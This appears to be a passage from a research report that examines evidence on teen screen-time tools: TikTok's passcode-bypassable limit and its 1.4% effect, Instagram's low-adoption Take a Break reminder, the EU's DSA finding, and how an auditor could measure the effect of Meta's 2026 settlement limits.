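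The 1.4% fall was far below the 10% threshold, so the threshold itself did not cause the weak result. Such thresholds probably have more influence earlier, when a team chooses which designs to propose. The Hawai‘i Attorney General quotes guidance from TikTok's leadership to "keep stay duration impact within a reasonable threshold" and to have "no impact" on retention. For several safety features, the tolerated loss was "a maximum 5% drop in stay time" for minors, or about five and a half minutes from a daily average of 108.5 minutes. A team working under such guidance has little reason to propose a time limit that teenagers cannot bypass.

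In a document seeking approval for the screen time dashboard, TikTok's staff wrote that "we don't expect significant impact to stay time", because the dashboard only raised awareness. The Hawai‘i Attorney General alleges that minors' use did not change, as the staff had predicted. The document that reported this gave the reason that "minors do not have executive function to control their screen time". If that is right, a prompt that relies on a 14-year-old to decline another hour of videos has the same flaw.

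An executive described TikTok's "take a break" videos, which suggest that people stop scrolling, as a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective". The Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents* reports similar remarks about Family Pairing and age checks. These documents are good evidence that TikTok valued the tools for reassuring people other than its users. They do not show that the tools led any parent to keep a child on TikTok or any legislator to drop a bill.

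They also don't show that teenagers were happy with the time they spent. In a February 2020 survey of more than 2,300 TikTok users, average agreement with the statement "I spend too much time on TikTok" was 4.0 out of 5. For users who feel that way, capping how much a time limit may reduce their use works against something they want.

### The European Commission's finding

The European Commission reached a similar view of TikTok's time tools but did not publish a figure in minutes. Its case falls under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

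In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, published on 6 February 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had failed on both counts. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It found that the time management tools did not seem to help people reduce their use, because the tools "are easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". It also criticised the parental controls because parents need time and skill to set them up.

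The Commission also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. According to an internal TikTok document cited by the Hawai‘i Attorney General, 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. A limit on total minutes doesn't by itself prevent night-time use, because a teenager can spend the whole hour at 2 a.m.

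The Commission wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, not just add better reminders. Its examples are switching off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommendation system. The Commission based its view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to information requests, as well as a review of scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The announcement includes no estimate of how much any of the proposed changes would reduce use.

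*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the finding "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge it by every available means. A fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for 2025 turnover of as much as $186 billion, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

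TikTok can respond to the preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made that decision, but it has widened its case. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and in November, on the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommended videos. The November finding concerns feeds that keep showing people similar and potentially harmful videos, so it does not decide whether the time tools work.

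### A measured effect and a judgement from design

Kentucky's figure and the Commission's finding both suggest that easily dismissed prompts hardly change use. Kentucky's figure comes from TikTok's test, which measured what happened when teenagers saw the prompt. The Commission, as far as its announcement shows, reasoned from how the tools work that most people will dismiss a prompt if they easily can. The agreement is reassuring, but the two are not fully independent, because the Commission had access to TikTok's internal data and may have seen the same experiment.

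Judging a feature by its design has the great advantage that anyone can do it. The Associated Press spotted the problem with the passcode on the day TikTok announced it. The public learned the measured effect 19 months later, and only because of a botched redaction. A regulator that could act only on measured effects would rely on companies to run the right tests and hand over the results.

But judging a feature by its design doesn't show how much it will change use, and the judgement can underestimate or overestimate the effect. A prompt that takes a few seconds to dismiss might still help someone who had lost track of time. A lock that nobody can open might only push teenagers to a second account or a web browser, where, according to the Hawai‘i Attorney General, Family Pairing's controls do not apply. A sensible reviewer would also not have predicted that the celebrity sleep videos in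 China would increase late-night use.

A measurement avoids these mistakes, but it applies only to the version the company tested and does not show what caused the result. With TikTok's 1.4%, teenagers may have typed in the code without thinking, switched off the limit in the first week or moved to another account. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The Commission's point about friction is a plausible explanation, and TikTok could test it by randomly assigning teenagers to the present passcode, a code that only a parent knows, or a lock that lasts until morning.

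Such a test would also give a measurable meaning to "effective", a word that the law uses and the Commission's announcement leaves undefined. Suppose the overnight lock reduced average use from 108.5 minutes to 95, with no sign that teenagers were making up the time elsewhere. That 12% fall would give the Commission good evidence that stronger friction works. It would also be enough to trigger the redesign that Kentucky says TikTok had planned.

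## Instagram's Take a Break reminder and daily limit

TikTok turned its time limit on by default for teenagers but let them bypass it by entering a passcode. Instagram launched its break reminder, Take a Break, off by default, and hardly any teenagers turned it on. Meta, Instagram's owner, published a figure at launch that made the feature sound popular. Lawsuits made the low adoption numbers public years later.

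### The figure Meta published in 2021

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced Take a Break on 7 December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress about social media and young people. According to Digital Trends' *Instagram's Take a Break feature will nudge teens to spend less time*, users had to turn the reminder on in their settings and choose how long they could scroll before it appeared, starting at ten minutes. The reminder then suggested a ten-minute pause. Instagram also said it would send teenagers notifications encouraging them to set it up.

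Mosseri's *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online* (2021) reported one result from early tests: "once teens set the reminders, more than 90% of them keep them on". There is no sign that this keep rate was wrong, but Mosseri left out the adoption rate, the share of teenagers who set reminders in the first place. A parent therefore could not tell whether the 90% applied to most teenagers on Instagram or to a few in every thousand.

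Lawyers for four US states questioned Mosseri about this omission in a federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that he agreed parents could not have known that only 1% to 2% of teenagers would use the feature, and that Meta had never disclosed the figure. A settlement ended the trial that week, so the court never decided whether the omission was deceptive.

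Meta may have known before launch that demand was weak. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, an AFP story, reports that the low adoption rate came from early testing. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Mosseri told the court that "most teens didn't want it" and that Instagram went ahead anyway. Neither account dates the internal document that recorded the adoption rate, and that date is needed to judge whether the 2021 post was careless or misleading.

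### How many teenagers used it

The internal document reported 1.8% adoption. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave the jury much lower figures. Meta gave another figure in its written answers to the plaintiffs' questions. *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis* (Christakis, 2025) tabulates those answers. Christakis, a paediatrician, wrote the report for the plaintiffs suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

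The table's last column shows how much average use would fall if every teenager counted took one ten-minute break a day and did not make up the time later.

| Share of teenagers | What it counts | Period | Average saving per teenager per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.165% | Switched the reminder on and then took the break | 2022 | 1.0 second |
| 0.18% | Activated the reminder | First half of 2022 | 1.1 seconds |
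| 0.2% | A later review by Volichenko's team, probably of the same thing as the 0.165% | Not reported | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.45% | "Adoption rate", with no further definition | January 2023 to September 2024 | 2.7 seconds |
| 1.8% | "Adoption rate", or teenagers who "used" the feature | Not reported | 10.8 seconds |

News reports differ on what the lowest figure measures. The table uses the definition in The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, which relays Bloomberg's account of the testimony. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* says instead that 0.165% of teenagers "enabled" the reminder. MLex (2026), whose reporter was in the courtroom, calls the figure an adoption rate among regular teenage users. The Next Web's definition is the most specific, and it is stricter than an adoption rate because it excludes people who switched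 the reminder on and ignored it.

That could explain much of the gap between 0.165% and 1.8%. If 1.8% of teenagers had switched the reminder on and 0.165% had also taken a break, about one in eleven of them was acting on it. But the 0.18% figure from Novaknown's *Instagram's Teen 'Break' Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026), a secondary account, counts against this explanation because it supposedly covers everyone who activated the feature. The documents may also describe different dates or groups, such as weekly users in one and monthly users in another.

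Whether adoption is 1.8% or 0.165% makes little difference to total time. To match even the 90 seconds or so a day that TikTok's 60-minute limit saved on average, each teenager using Take a Break would have to cut 83 minutes a day at 1.8%, or 15 hours at 0.165%.

Ten minutes a day is a guess, but evidence from TikTok suggests it is about the right size. Christakis cites a TikTok analysis, which estimated that a revised set of screen time tools cut use by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends. This was probably the effect on minors who used the tools. Only 0.29% of users had taken up the earlier version. If uptake stayed anywhere near that, an average cut of 10 minutes across all minors would have required each minor who used the tools to save more than 50 hours a day.

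### How a true keep rate can hide a tiny effect

The saving from an opt-in reminder is the product of three quantities:

average time saved = share who switch it on × share of those who keep it on × time each of them saves

Suppose 0.2% of teenagers switch the reminder on, 90% of them keep it, and each who keeps it saves ten minutes a day. The average saving across all teenagers is then 1.08 seconds a day. Raising the keep rate to its maximum of 100% would increase that only to 1.2 seconds. Raising adoption could increase it much more, because adoption could still grow several hundredfold.

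If half of all teenagers switch on a second reminder, 45% of them keep it, and those who keep it save ten minutes each, the average saving across all teenagers is 135 seconds. That is 125 times the saving from the first reminder, although the second would look half as good if judged by keep rate alone.

A high keep rate is also easy to get when few people opt in, because teenagers who look in the settings for a break reminder are unusually keen to have one. Others may keep it because it never appears. Someone who sets it for 30 minutes of continuous scrolling, but never scrolls for more than 20, has no reason to turn it off. People who habitually dismiss the reminder may not bother to turn it off either.

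Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that Instagram has so many teenage users that even these percentages amount to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. If Instagram had 100 million teenage users, for illustration, 0.2% would be 200,000 people. If each took a ten-minute break every day, together they would spend about 33,000 fewer hours a day on Instagram. That could be worthwhile for them, and a reminder costs Meta little to provide, but the other 998 of every 1,000 teenagers would be unaffected.

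Stekloff also asked whether a communication about the tool had been a sham. "No, it was accurate," Volichenko replied, adding that the team had reached its goal but that he "did not think it was an ambitious enough goal". His mention of a goal suggests he was talking about his team's report of its results. He had left Meta in 2018 and returned four months after Mosseri published the 90% figure, so he was not well placed to say what Mosseri knew at the time. His answer is hard to reconcile with Novaknown's report that Meta lowered its adoption target for early 2022 from 0.6% to 0.25% and then reached only 0.18%, though he may have meant a different goal.

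None of these figures measures a change in time spent on Instagram. Mosseri told the court the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Volichenko said the main problem the feature was meant to address "was not moved in any material manner". MLex also quotes him recalling that his manager told him not to worry about "the effectiveness number being low". So Meta seems to have measured the feature's effect as well as its adoption, and an auditor should ask specifically for the "effectiveness number".

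### Lack of interest or the wrong default

Mosseri's explanation, that most teenagers did not want the reminder, is plausible, since people open Instagram to use it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the states' first witness, blamed the design. He called Take a Break "designed to fail" because most people never change a default and users could snooze the reminder. He compared it to a car whose driver has to switch on the airbag before every trip.

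TikTok's figures allow a rough comparison, because the company offered similar tools to the same users with different defaults. According to Christakis's table of TikTok's answers, these were the shares of users with each tool in January 2025:

| TikTok tool | Default for under-18s | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Daily screen time limit | On | 83.8% |
| Screen time breaks | Off | 1.4% |
| Sleep reminders | Off | 0.9% |

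The tools differ in other ways, but the sixtyfold gap between the daily limit and the break reminder is too large to be explained by user preference. TikTok's opt-in break reminder also reached about the same share of users as Instagram's, if the 1.8% figure is right. That makes it less likely that Meta did something unusual to suppress Take a Break. An ordinary opt-in reminder seems to reach at most one or two people in a hundred.

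Lack of interest does not fully explain the low numbers either. Between 20% and 43% of TikTok users had said they would use screen time tools, but 0.29% took up the first version. People often say in surveys that they will do sensible things and then don't, so true demand was surely lower than 20%. Still, stated interest was at least 69 times actual uptake, and some of those users probably meant what they said and never found the setting.

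Turning a wellbeing feature on by default gets it to more people but doesn't necessarily save them much time. More than three-quarters of the users in TikTok's figures had the 60-minute limit on throughout 2024, yet in the company's experiment the limit had cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%. If Instagram had turned Take a Break on for everyone, far more people would have seen the reminder, but they could still have snoozed it.

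### The default that Meta refused

Volichenko's team asked for Take a Break to be on by default but did not get approval. According to MLex, the team thought it unrealistic to ask for every teenager, so it narrowed the proposal to 13-year-olds just joining Instagram, which managers also rejected. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the reason Volichenko gave: "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." Core metrics are Meta's measures of how long and how often people use its products.

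In AFP's slightly different report, Volichenko said that leaders refused to switch on Quiet Mode, which silences notifications, for younger teenagers, and that defaults would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. The team may have made both requests. The reports agree about the reason, which Volichenko had already given in a deposition, according to Novaknown.

This testimony is good evidence of Meta's incentive. Managers expected a default to reduce use and did not want that. Volichenko described a fear of "large declines in these core metrics", which several levels of leadership would have had to report upwards and explain. A manager in that position has a personal reason to refuse, whatever they think about teenagers' sleep. Béjar told the jury that pay at Meta was tied to keeping people online, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach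 to kids, former engineer testifies*.

Even the narrow proposal would have become expensive over time. New 13-year-olds are a small part of Instagram's audience in any one month, but after five years nearly every teenager who had signed up at 13 would have started with the reminder on. Managers who refused the smaller request may have thought it would eventually have much the same effect as the larger one.

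Meta's refusal to turn the reminder on by default does not show that doing so would have cut use by much. The reported fear of large declines was a forecast, and the accounts of the testimony mention no experiment behind it. TikTok's staff had expected their default limit to reduce use more than it did. Meta could have tested its forecast by switching the reminder on for a random 1% of new 13-year-olds and comparing their total time over six months with that of other new 13-year-olds. If the forecast was right, Meta passed up an effective wellbeing feature, and if not, it could have turned the reminder on by default with almost no loss of use.

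Christakis writes that Meta tested Take a Break to make sure it did not reduce engagement too much. This would be a guardrail like TikTok's 10% threshold, but he gives no number and cites no document. His claim that the platforms chose opt-in designs because few people would use them has a little more support. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, accepted in court that the company knew adoption would be lower without a default-on setting. That does not show the company wanted low adoption, since companies make most new settings opt-in.

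Volichenko's account of his manager's remarks bears more directly on intent. He said that when he raised the low numbers, the manager told him that "the team existed partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". MLex reports that Meta has pointed to Take a Break in other trials as evidence that it took concrete steps against excessive use. One manager's remark, recalled by an employee who soon resigned over the company's values, cannot establish why Meta funded the team. However, Volichenko testified under subpoena and without pay, which removes one reason to doubt him.

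If the feature did reassure people, the effect on total time could easily outweigh the small direct saving. Suppose teenagers on Instagram each spend an hour a day there, or 3,600 seconds, and the reminder saves each of them one second per day. That saving would disappear if, for every 3,600 teenagers, one parent heard about the reminder and let a child keep the app as a result. Nobody has shown that this happened.

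### The shortest daily limit goes up to 30 minutes

Since 2018, Instagram has also had a daily limit, which shows a notice once a person has spent a chosen amount of time in the app that day. In February 2022, two months after Take a Break appeared, Instagram removed the 10- and 15-minute options and made 30 minutes the new minimum, as Vanian (2022) reports in *Instagram just made it harder to limit your time on the app*.

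MacRumors' *Instagram Limits Users' Ability to Limit How Much Time They Spend* adds that some people had been able to choose as little as five minutes. The new menu offered 30 minutes, 45 minutes, one hour, two hours and three hours, with three hours already selected. People with a ten-minute limit could keep it, but they saw another message that the value was "no longer supported".

Instagram told Vanian that it had changed the options "to avoid sending people multiple notifications at the same time", since Take a Break already offered ten-minute intervals. This explanation has some merit, because a person who opened the app once a day, with both tools set to ten minutes, would have got both messages at once.

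But Take a Break measures one continuous stretch of scrolling, while the daily limit adds up the whole day's use. Someone who opens Instagram twelve times a day for five minutes each time would reach a ten-minute daily limit at the end of the second visit. They would never see a ten-minute Take a Break reminder, because no visit lasts long enough. After the change, the earliest daily limit alert this person could choose came at the end of the sixth visit.

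Four years later, Stekloff got Volichenko to agree that Take a Break would not suit every teenager, because this kind of user, who opens the app many times a day, may have a problem and never trigger the reminder. The short daily limit could have reached these users.

Avoiding duplicate messages does not explain why Instagram preselected three hours. A preselected option becomes the default for anyone who taps through the menu, and a three-hour limit will never affect most people. Vanian connects the change to Meta's latest results, in which Facebook reported its first fall in users. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but a designer could also have been tidying up two overlapping features.

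The change probably had little effect on use, because few people are likely to have chosen a limit of 10 or 15 minutes. It is weaker evidence of incentive than the refused default, because no reason for it appears in any testimony or document. It shows why an auditor should check the range of settings as well as whether a tool exists, since a list of Instagram's wellbeing features would have included "daily limit" both before and after the change.

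### What 97% shows about time

In September 2024, Meta launched Teen Accounts, which automatically put under-18s into stricter settings. Mosseri testified that this made the earlier low adoption "entirely moot" and denied that Instagram had stalled. The states' lawyer replied that the change came after the states sued in 2023. Both can be right, since a change prompted by a lawsuit can still help teenagers.

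It is not entirely clear which reminder became the default. News reports of the trial say it was Take a Break. Christakis's table of Meta's written answers lists the daily limit as on by default for under-18s but has "N/A" beside Take a Break. The adoption figures in it stop a week after Teen Accounts launched. Novaknown describes the new default as a notice after 60 minutes of use in a day. Possibly Meta incorporated the old reminder into the new accounts and people kept using its name. The difference matters to users because a notice after an hour in total may come once a day, while a break reminder can interrupt every long session.

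In 2025, Meta said that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions on. This figure is far more informative than the 90% from 2021 because Instagram applies the restrictions to young teenagers' accounts automatically, so the share who keep them on is close to an adoption rate. Low adoption is no longer a problem for the accounts covered.

The 97% figure is still very weak evidence about time use, because it covers a bundle of settings that includes private accounts, message limits and sensitive-content filters. A teenager may be content with the bundle while ignoring the time notice. According to Christakis, under-16s also have to enrol in parental supervision and get a parent's permission to turn the restrictions off. Dismissing the notice takes one tap, so a 14-year-old who finds it pointless has good reason to leave it on and keep scrolling.

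The figure also leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings without a parent, and teenagers who have given Instagram an adult's date of birth. Their choices would be better evidence of what teenagers want.

Meta could quite easily measure the effect of the notice by delaying it for a random group of new Teen Accounts, leaving every other protection in place, and comparing the two groups' total time on Instagram after a year. A quicker check would be to record how many people close the app within a minute of the notice, how many of them return within the hour, and how both numbers change between the first week and the tenth.

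### Outside tests and parental controls

Outsiders cannot run that experiment, but they can check whether Meta's tools do what the company says. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Béjar, researchers from New York University and Northeastern University, and campaign groups including Fairplay and ParentsSOS tested 47 safety tools and found that eight (17%) worked as described. According to overturned's summary of the results, *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*, nearly two-thirds were broken, ineffective or discontinued.

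The testers used their own Teen Accounts. To check a filter for offensive language, for example, they sent abusive phrases from one Teen Account to another, and the messages arrived without a warning. Meta replied that it had designed the filter only for message requests, according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The two sides disagreed partly about what the tool was for, which is a common problem when outsiders grade a feature against a company's description.

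The overall score covers messaging, content and contact tools as well as time tools, so it can't be used to grade the 60-minute notice alone. Researchers can use a test account to establish that a notice appears after 60 minutes, how many taps it takes to dismiss, and whether it comes back. These checks are useful, especially when a company has quietly dropped some of its tools. But a researcher running a test has no wish to keep scrolling, so the test can't show what a teenager does after seeing the notice.

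Parental supervision is the only Instagram time tool that adds real friction. Novaknown notes that a parent who sets it up can choose a daily limit that blocks the app. According to Meta's answers, adoption of supervision was 0.38% in March 2025, three years after launch. Snapchat's equivalent had reached 0.33% of young users after ten months, according to Christakis. In Oakland, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever published the share of teen accounts with parental controls.

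Christakis also cites a review of 40 studies that, by his account, found little or no effect from technology meant to moderate children's screen use. He reports that 45% of parents in one survey said their child had tried to disable or get around parental controls. Even so, a limit that locks the app should cut each user's time more than a notice does, but low adoption reduces its overall effect. If the 0.38% were all teenagers whose parents had set a blocking limit, and each used Instagram for 30 minutes less a day, average daily use would fall by just under seven seconds. A notice that reached nearly every teenager could have the same effect if it got each of them to close the app seven seconds sooner.

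## The 2026 Meta settlement and its independent auditor

In August 2026, Meta agreed to give teenagers on Instagram and Facebook a daily time limit that they cannot dismiss or switch off themselves. The agreement ended the Oakland trial at which Mosseri and Volichenko had testified about Take a Break. It is a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order, so a state that believes Meta has broken the terms can return to the same court instead of filing a new lawsuit.

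The judgment resolves the claims of four dozen states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Only California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were at trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*, calls their case a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the other claims are worth. Texas reached a separate agreement (American Enterprise Institute, 2026, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*).

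The two sides asked for approval on 26 August, and the court entered the judgment the same day. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the judgment took effect on 27 August, and Meta's deadlines run from that date.

The court's approval is not evidence that the limits will work. Under the legal test set out in the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the terms had to be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law. The lawyers argued that they were, partly because the talks had lasted more than two years and involved technical experts. A judge can accept their argument without seeing an estimate of how many minutes the limits will cut from use. Meta maintained that it had acted lawfully throughout.

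### What changes for teenagers

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office lists the main terms for users aged 13 to 17 in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Some of these terms become stricter if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable rules.

| Feature | Terms for Meta now | Terms if the rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, for five years | 60 minutes on "each platform", for ten years |
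| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., for ten years |
| Pauses | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes | No change listed |
| Push notifications | None from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays in the school year | No change listed |

Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap", while the joint motion calls it a default. Both descriptions fit because teenagers can't increase the limit themselves but a parent can, as the privacy campaign group EPIC explains. This makes it much harder for teenagers to bypass than TikTok's 60-minute limit, which they could pass by typing in a code and which cut their use by about 1.4%. The main uncertainty now is whether parents will increase the limit.

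The pauses are harder to judge because it is unclear whether users can easily dismiss them. Minnesota describes them as mandatory, which may only mean that Meta has to show them, and Tech Policy Press describes them as prompts. If users can dismiss a pause with one tap, it is much like Take a Break switched on for everyone. If the 60- and 90-minute limits count the whole day's use, the pauses could still reach people who make many short visits, whom Take a Break missed.

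The night block should cut use after midnight on every account it covers, but it may not cut total time. A teenager who spends 100 minutes a day on Instagram, 30 of them after midnight, could move those 30 minutes to the evening and stay under the two-hour limit. Their sleep might improve a good deal while their total time stayed the same.

Minnesota lists the notification rule under "limited school-time access", but the rule as described there only silences alerts, so a teenager can still open the app in class. In Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications, an early fall in use later reversed, which is a reason to track the effects of this rule for at least a year. The same may not happen here, because Facebook dropped notifications based on their relevance, while the settlement silences them based on the time of day.

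Direct messages are also exempt, which is reasonable because a lock on the feed need not cut a teenager off from friends or family. But the exemption also lets teenagers switch from other features to messages within the same app. If messages do not count towards the two hours, someone who uses Instagram for 130 minutes, 20 of them in messages, never reaches the limit. An auditor would need separate figures for messages, all other use, and the total.

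### The auditor's job

According to Minnesota's announcement, the states and an auditor independent of Meta will regularly check both "implementation" and "efficacy". The Wisconsin Department of Justice says almost the same, but assigns the states' work to a committee. MLex calls the auditor the settlement's "key enforcement pillar" and reports that the committee consists of six attorneys general from both parties. Together they will decide whether Meta is complying with the terms.

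According to the California Attorney General's Office, Meta will "bring on" the auditor, who will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly and be allowed to take concerns to the attorneys general. The outsiders who tested Instagram's safety tools had only their own test accounts. If the auditor's access includes Meta's logs, the auditor could also see what millions of teenagers do after a pause appears.

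These accounts describe two different jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that an auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, which means checking whether the company has built what it promised. Minnesota and Wisconsin add efficacy, which should mean whether the features achieve something. The table shows how much the two kinds of audit can differ.

| Feature | Compliance question | Effect question |
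|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Do the apps lock after two hours on every known teenage account? | How much less time do all teenagers spend, including those whose parents lifted the limit? |
| Pauses | Does a pause appear after 15 minutes? | How many people leave when they see it, and how soon do they come back? |
| Night block | Do the apps refuse to open at 2 a.m.? | Do teenagers sleep more, or do they use something else? |
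| Muted notifications | Do alerts stop at 8 a.m.? | Does use fall during school hours, and is it still lower a year later? |
| Age checks | Does Meta run the checks it agreed to? | What share of real under-18s have a teenage account? |

An auditor can answer most of the compliance questions with test accounts, logs and interviews with engineers. To answer each effect question, the auditor has to compare what teenagers did with the feature to what they would have done without it.

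Minnesota's announcement does not define efficacy, set a target for minutes of use, or mention an experiment or comparison group. An auditor could call the daily limit effective because it locks the apps when it should, but under a broader definition the auditor would have to estimate the change in total time spent. Which definition applies depends on the judgment's audit clauses, which bind Meta as the press release does not. The words to look for in those clauses are "baseline", "control group", "holdout" and "time spent", along with any right to make Meta run a test or to publish the results.

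An auditor may want to keep the company that pays it as a client, and the committee of attorneys general is a useful check on that. But the attorneys general have announced a historic victory, so they too have some reason to prefer a report that the features are in place over one that the features changed little. Publishing the minutes would let people with no stake in the settlement check the conclusion.

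### Five teenagers and a two-hour cap

Even if Meta complies fully, the two-hour limit may not reduce use much. Suppose five teenagers use Facebook and Instagram for 20, 40, 60, 130 and 250 minutes a day, an average of 100, and Meta then introduces the limit exactly as agreed.

| Situation | Minutes a day for each teenager | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20, 40, 60, 130, 250 | 100 | |
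| The limit holds for everyone | 20, 40, 60, 120, 120 | 72 | −28% |
| The heaviest user's parent raises it to three hours | 20, 40, 60, 120, 180 | 84 | −16% |
| The heaviest user's parent lifts it | 20, 40, 60, 120, 250 | 98 | −2% |

A compliance audit would find Meta fully compliant in all of the last three rows, because every account started with the limit, the apps locked when they should have, and only a parent changed anything. Yet the reduction in the second row is fourteen times the reduction in the last.

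This is because the limit doesn't reduce use by the three lighter users. It can cut the five teenagers' combined use by at most 140 minutes a day, and 130 of those minutes come from one of them. If that teenager's parent lifts the limit, 93% of the possible reduction disappears, even though the other four families have kept the setting.

An 80% keep rate would therefore be accurate but nearly useless. Adding up the time that teenagers used to spend beyond two hours and reporting the share that the limit still covers would be much more informative. That share is 7% in the last row.

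No one knows how often parents will lift the limit. Very few parents use Instagram's parental supervision, which suggests that most don't go into the settings, and a limit still works if it stays on only because parents never change it. But the parents of the heaviest users are the most likely to face complaints every evening, so even if only a small share of limits are lifted, much of the saved time could be lost.

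Wrong ages could make the official figures understate how much teenagers use Meta's apps. Suppose the heaviest user keeps the teenage account for two hours a day and spends the other 130 minutes on a second account with an adult's date of birth. Meta's records for teenagers would show the average falling to 72 minutes, when the true average was 98. If the same person gave up the teenage account, the records would show four teenagers with an average of 60 minutes. Minnesota expects the new age checks to stop children from getting around the rule against under-13s. An auditor should test whether they do, and also whether 15-year-olds can pass as adults, which is a less obvious problem.

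The settlement could also keep some teenagers on the apps who would otherwise have left. For example, a sixth teenager's parents might be about to delete both apps, then leave them installed because the new limits are reassuring. Without the settlement, the six teenagers would average 83 minutes a day, counting the sixth as zero. If the limit holds for everyone and the sixth teenager uses the full two hours, the average is 80, so most of the benefit is gone. If the heaviest user's parent has also lifted the limit, the average is 102, and the settlement has increased total use. One family in six is surely too many, but an audit that looks only at people who still have an account would miss this effect even at a realistic rate.

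### Measuring the effect of a limit that everyone gets

The usual way to measure the limit's effect would be a holdout, which might leave a random 1% of teenagers without the limit for a year. If the court order requires Meta to give the limit to every teenager, Meta can't run a holdout unless the states and the judge agree.

A simple comparison of use before and after the launch would be unreliable. The judgment took effect just as American schools were reopening, and teenagers presumably have more time for Instagram in July than in October. If average use fell by 15 minutes between those months, the limit might have caused all of the drop or none of it. Comparing October with the previous October would account for the school calendar, but not for a new rival app or a change to the feed.

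One better option would be for Meta to start the limit a month early for a randomly chosen half of teenagers and use the other half as a comparison group until the deadline. That would show the immediate effect and probably how quickly teenagers find ways around the lock. It wouldn't show the effect on retention, which takes longer to appear.

An auditor could keep measuring after that by comparing how much people use the apps just before and just after they turn 18, when the terms stop covering them. If average use now jumps by eight minutes at that age, and there was no jump in earlier years, the limits were probably reducing use by about eight minutes. But other protections for teenagers end on the same day, so the jump would measure the combined effect of those protections and the limits. It would also provide little evidence about 13-year-olds, whose parents may be stricter.

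Meta could also randomly assign some volunteers to a stricter limit of 90 or 60 minutes and compare them with volunteers who keep the two-hour limit. This presumably wouldn't breach a judgment that requires a two-hour limit, and the company could follow both groups for as long as it liked. The comparison would show the effect of tightening the limit, which is useful to know before the one-hour version begins, but it would not measure the effect of the two-hour limit itself.

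Even without a comparison group, the auditor could estimate the largest reduction in use to expect directly from the two-hour limit. This is the average time teenagers spent beyond two hours a day before the launch, or 28 minutes in the example. If use falls by much less than that, the auditor should look for lifted limits, second accounts and exempt activity. If it falls by more, the pauses or the night block may also be reducing use, or use may have been falling anyway.

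### The research foundation

Outside researchers may get some of the data needed for this work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Meta's statement that the settlement will establish an independent social media research foundation. Meta will share "consented user data" with the foundation for research into teenagers' wellbeing. This could be an improvement, since outsiders have so far learned about the effects of time limits mainly from lawsuits.

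Asking for consent is right, but people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. Suppose everyone in the example except the heaviest user consents. The researchers see the average for the other four teenagers fall from 62.5 minutes to 60, a cut of 4%. The true cut across all five would be 28% if the limit held for the fifth teenager and 2% if a parent had lifted it, but the researchers would see 4% in both cases.

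The foundation could reduce this problem if Meta also gave it totals for all teenagers, with no information about individuals. Researchers could then check whether the volunteers resemble teenagers overall and give more weight to the kinds of users who are underrepresented. Volunteers would also suit a randomised experiment with stricter limits, because random assignment would make the two groups comparable even if neither was typical of teenagers in general.

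Data from Meta cannot show how teenagers spend the time they save. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". If that were always true, the limit could cut time on Instagram by 28% and leave total screen time unchanged. To measure this substitution under the settlement, the foundation would need volunteers to share the screen time records on their phones, which cover every app. The next section describes an experiment that measured this kind of substitution.

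### What Meta may say about the limits

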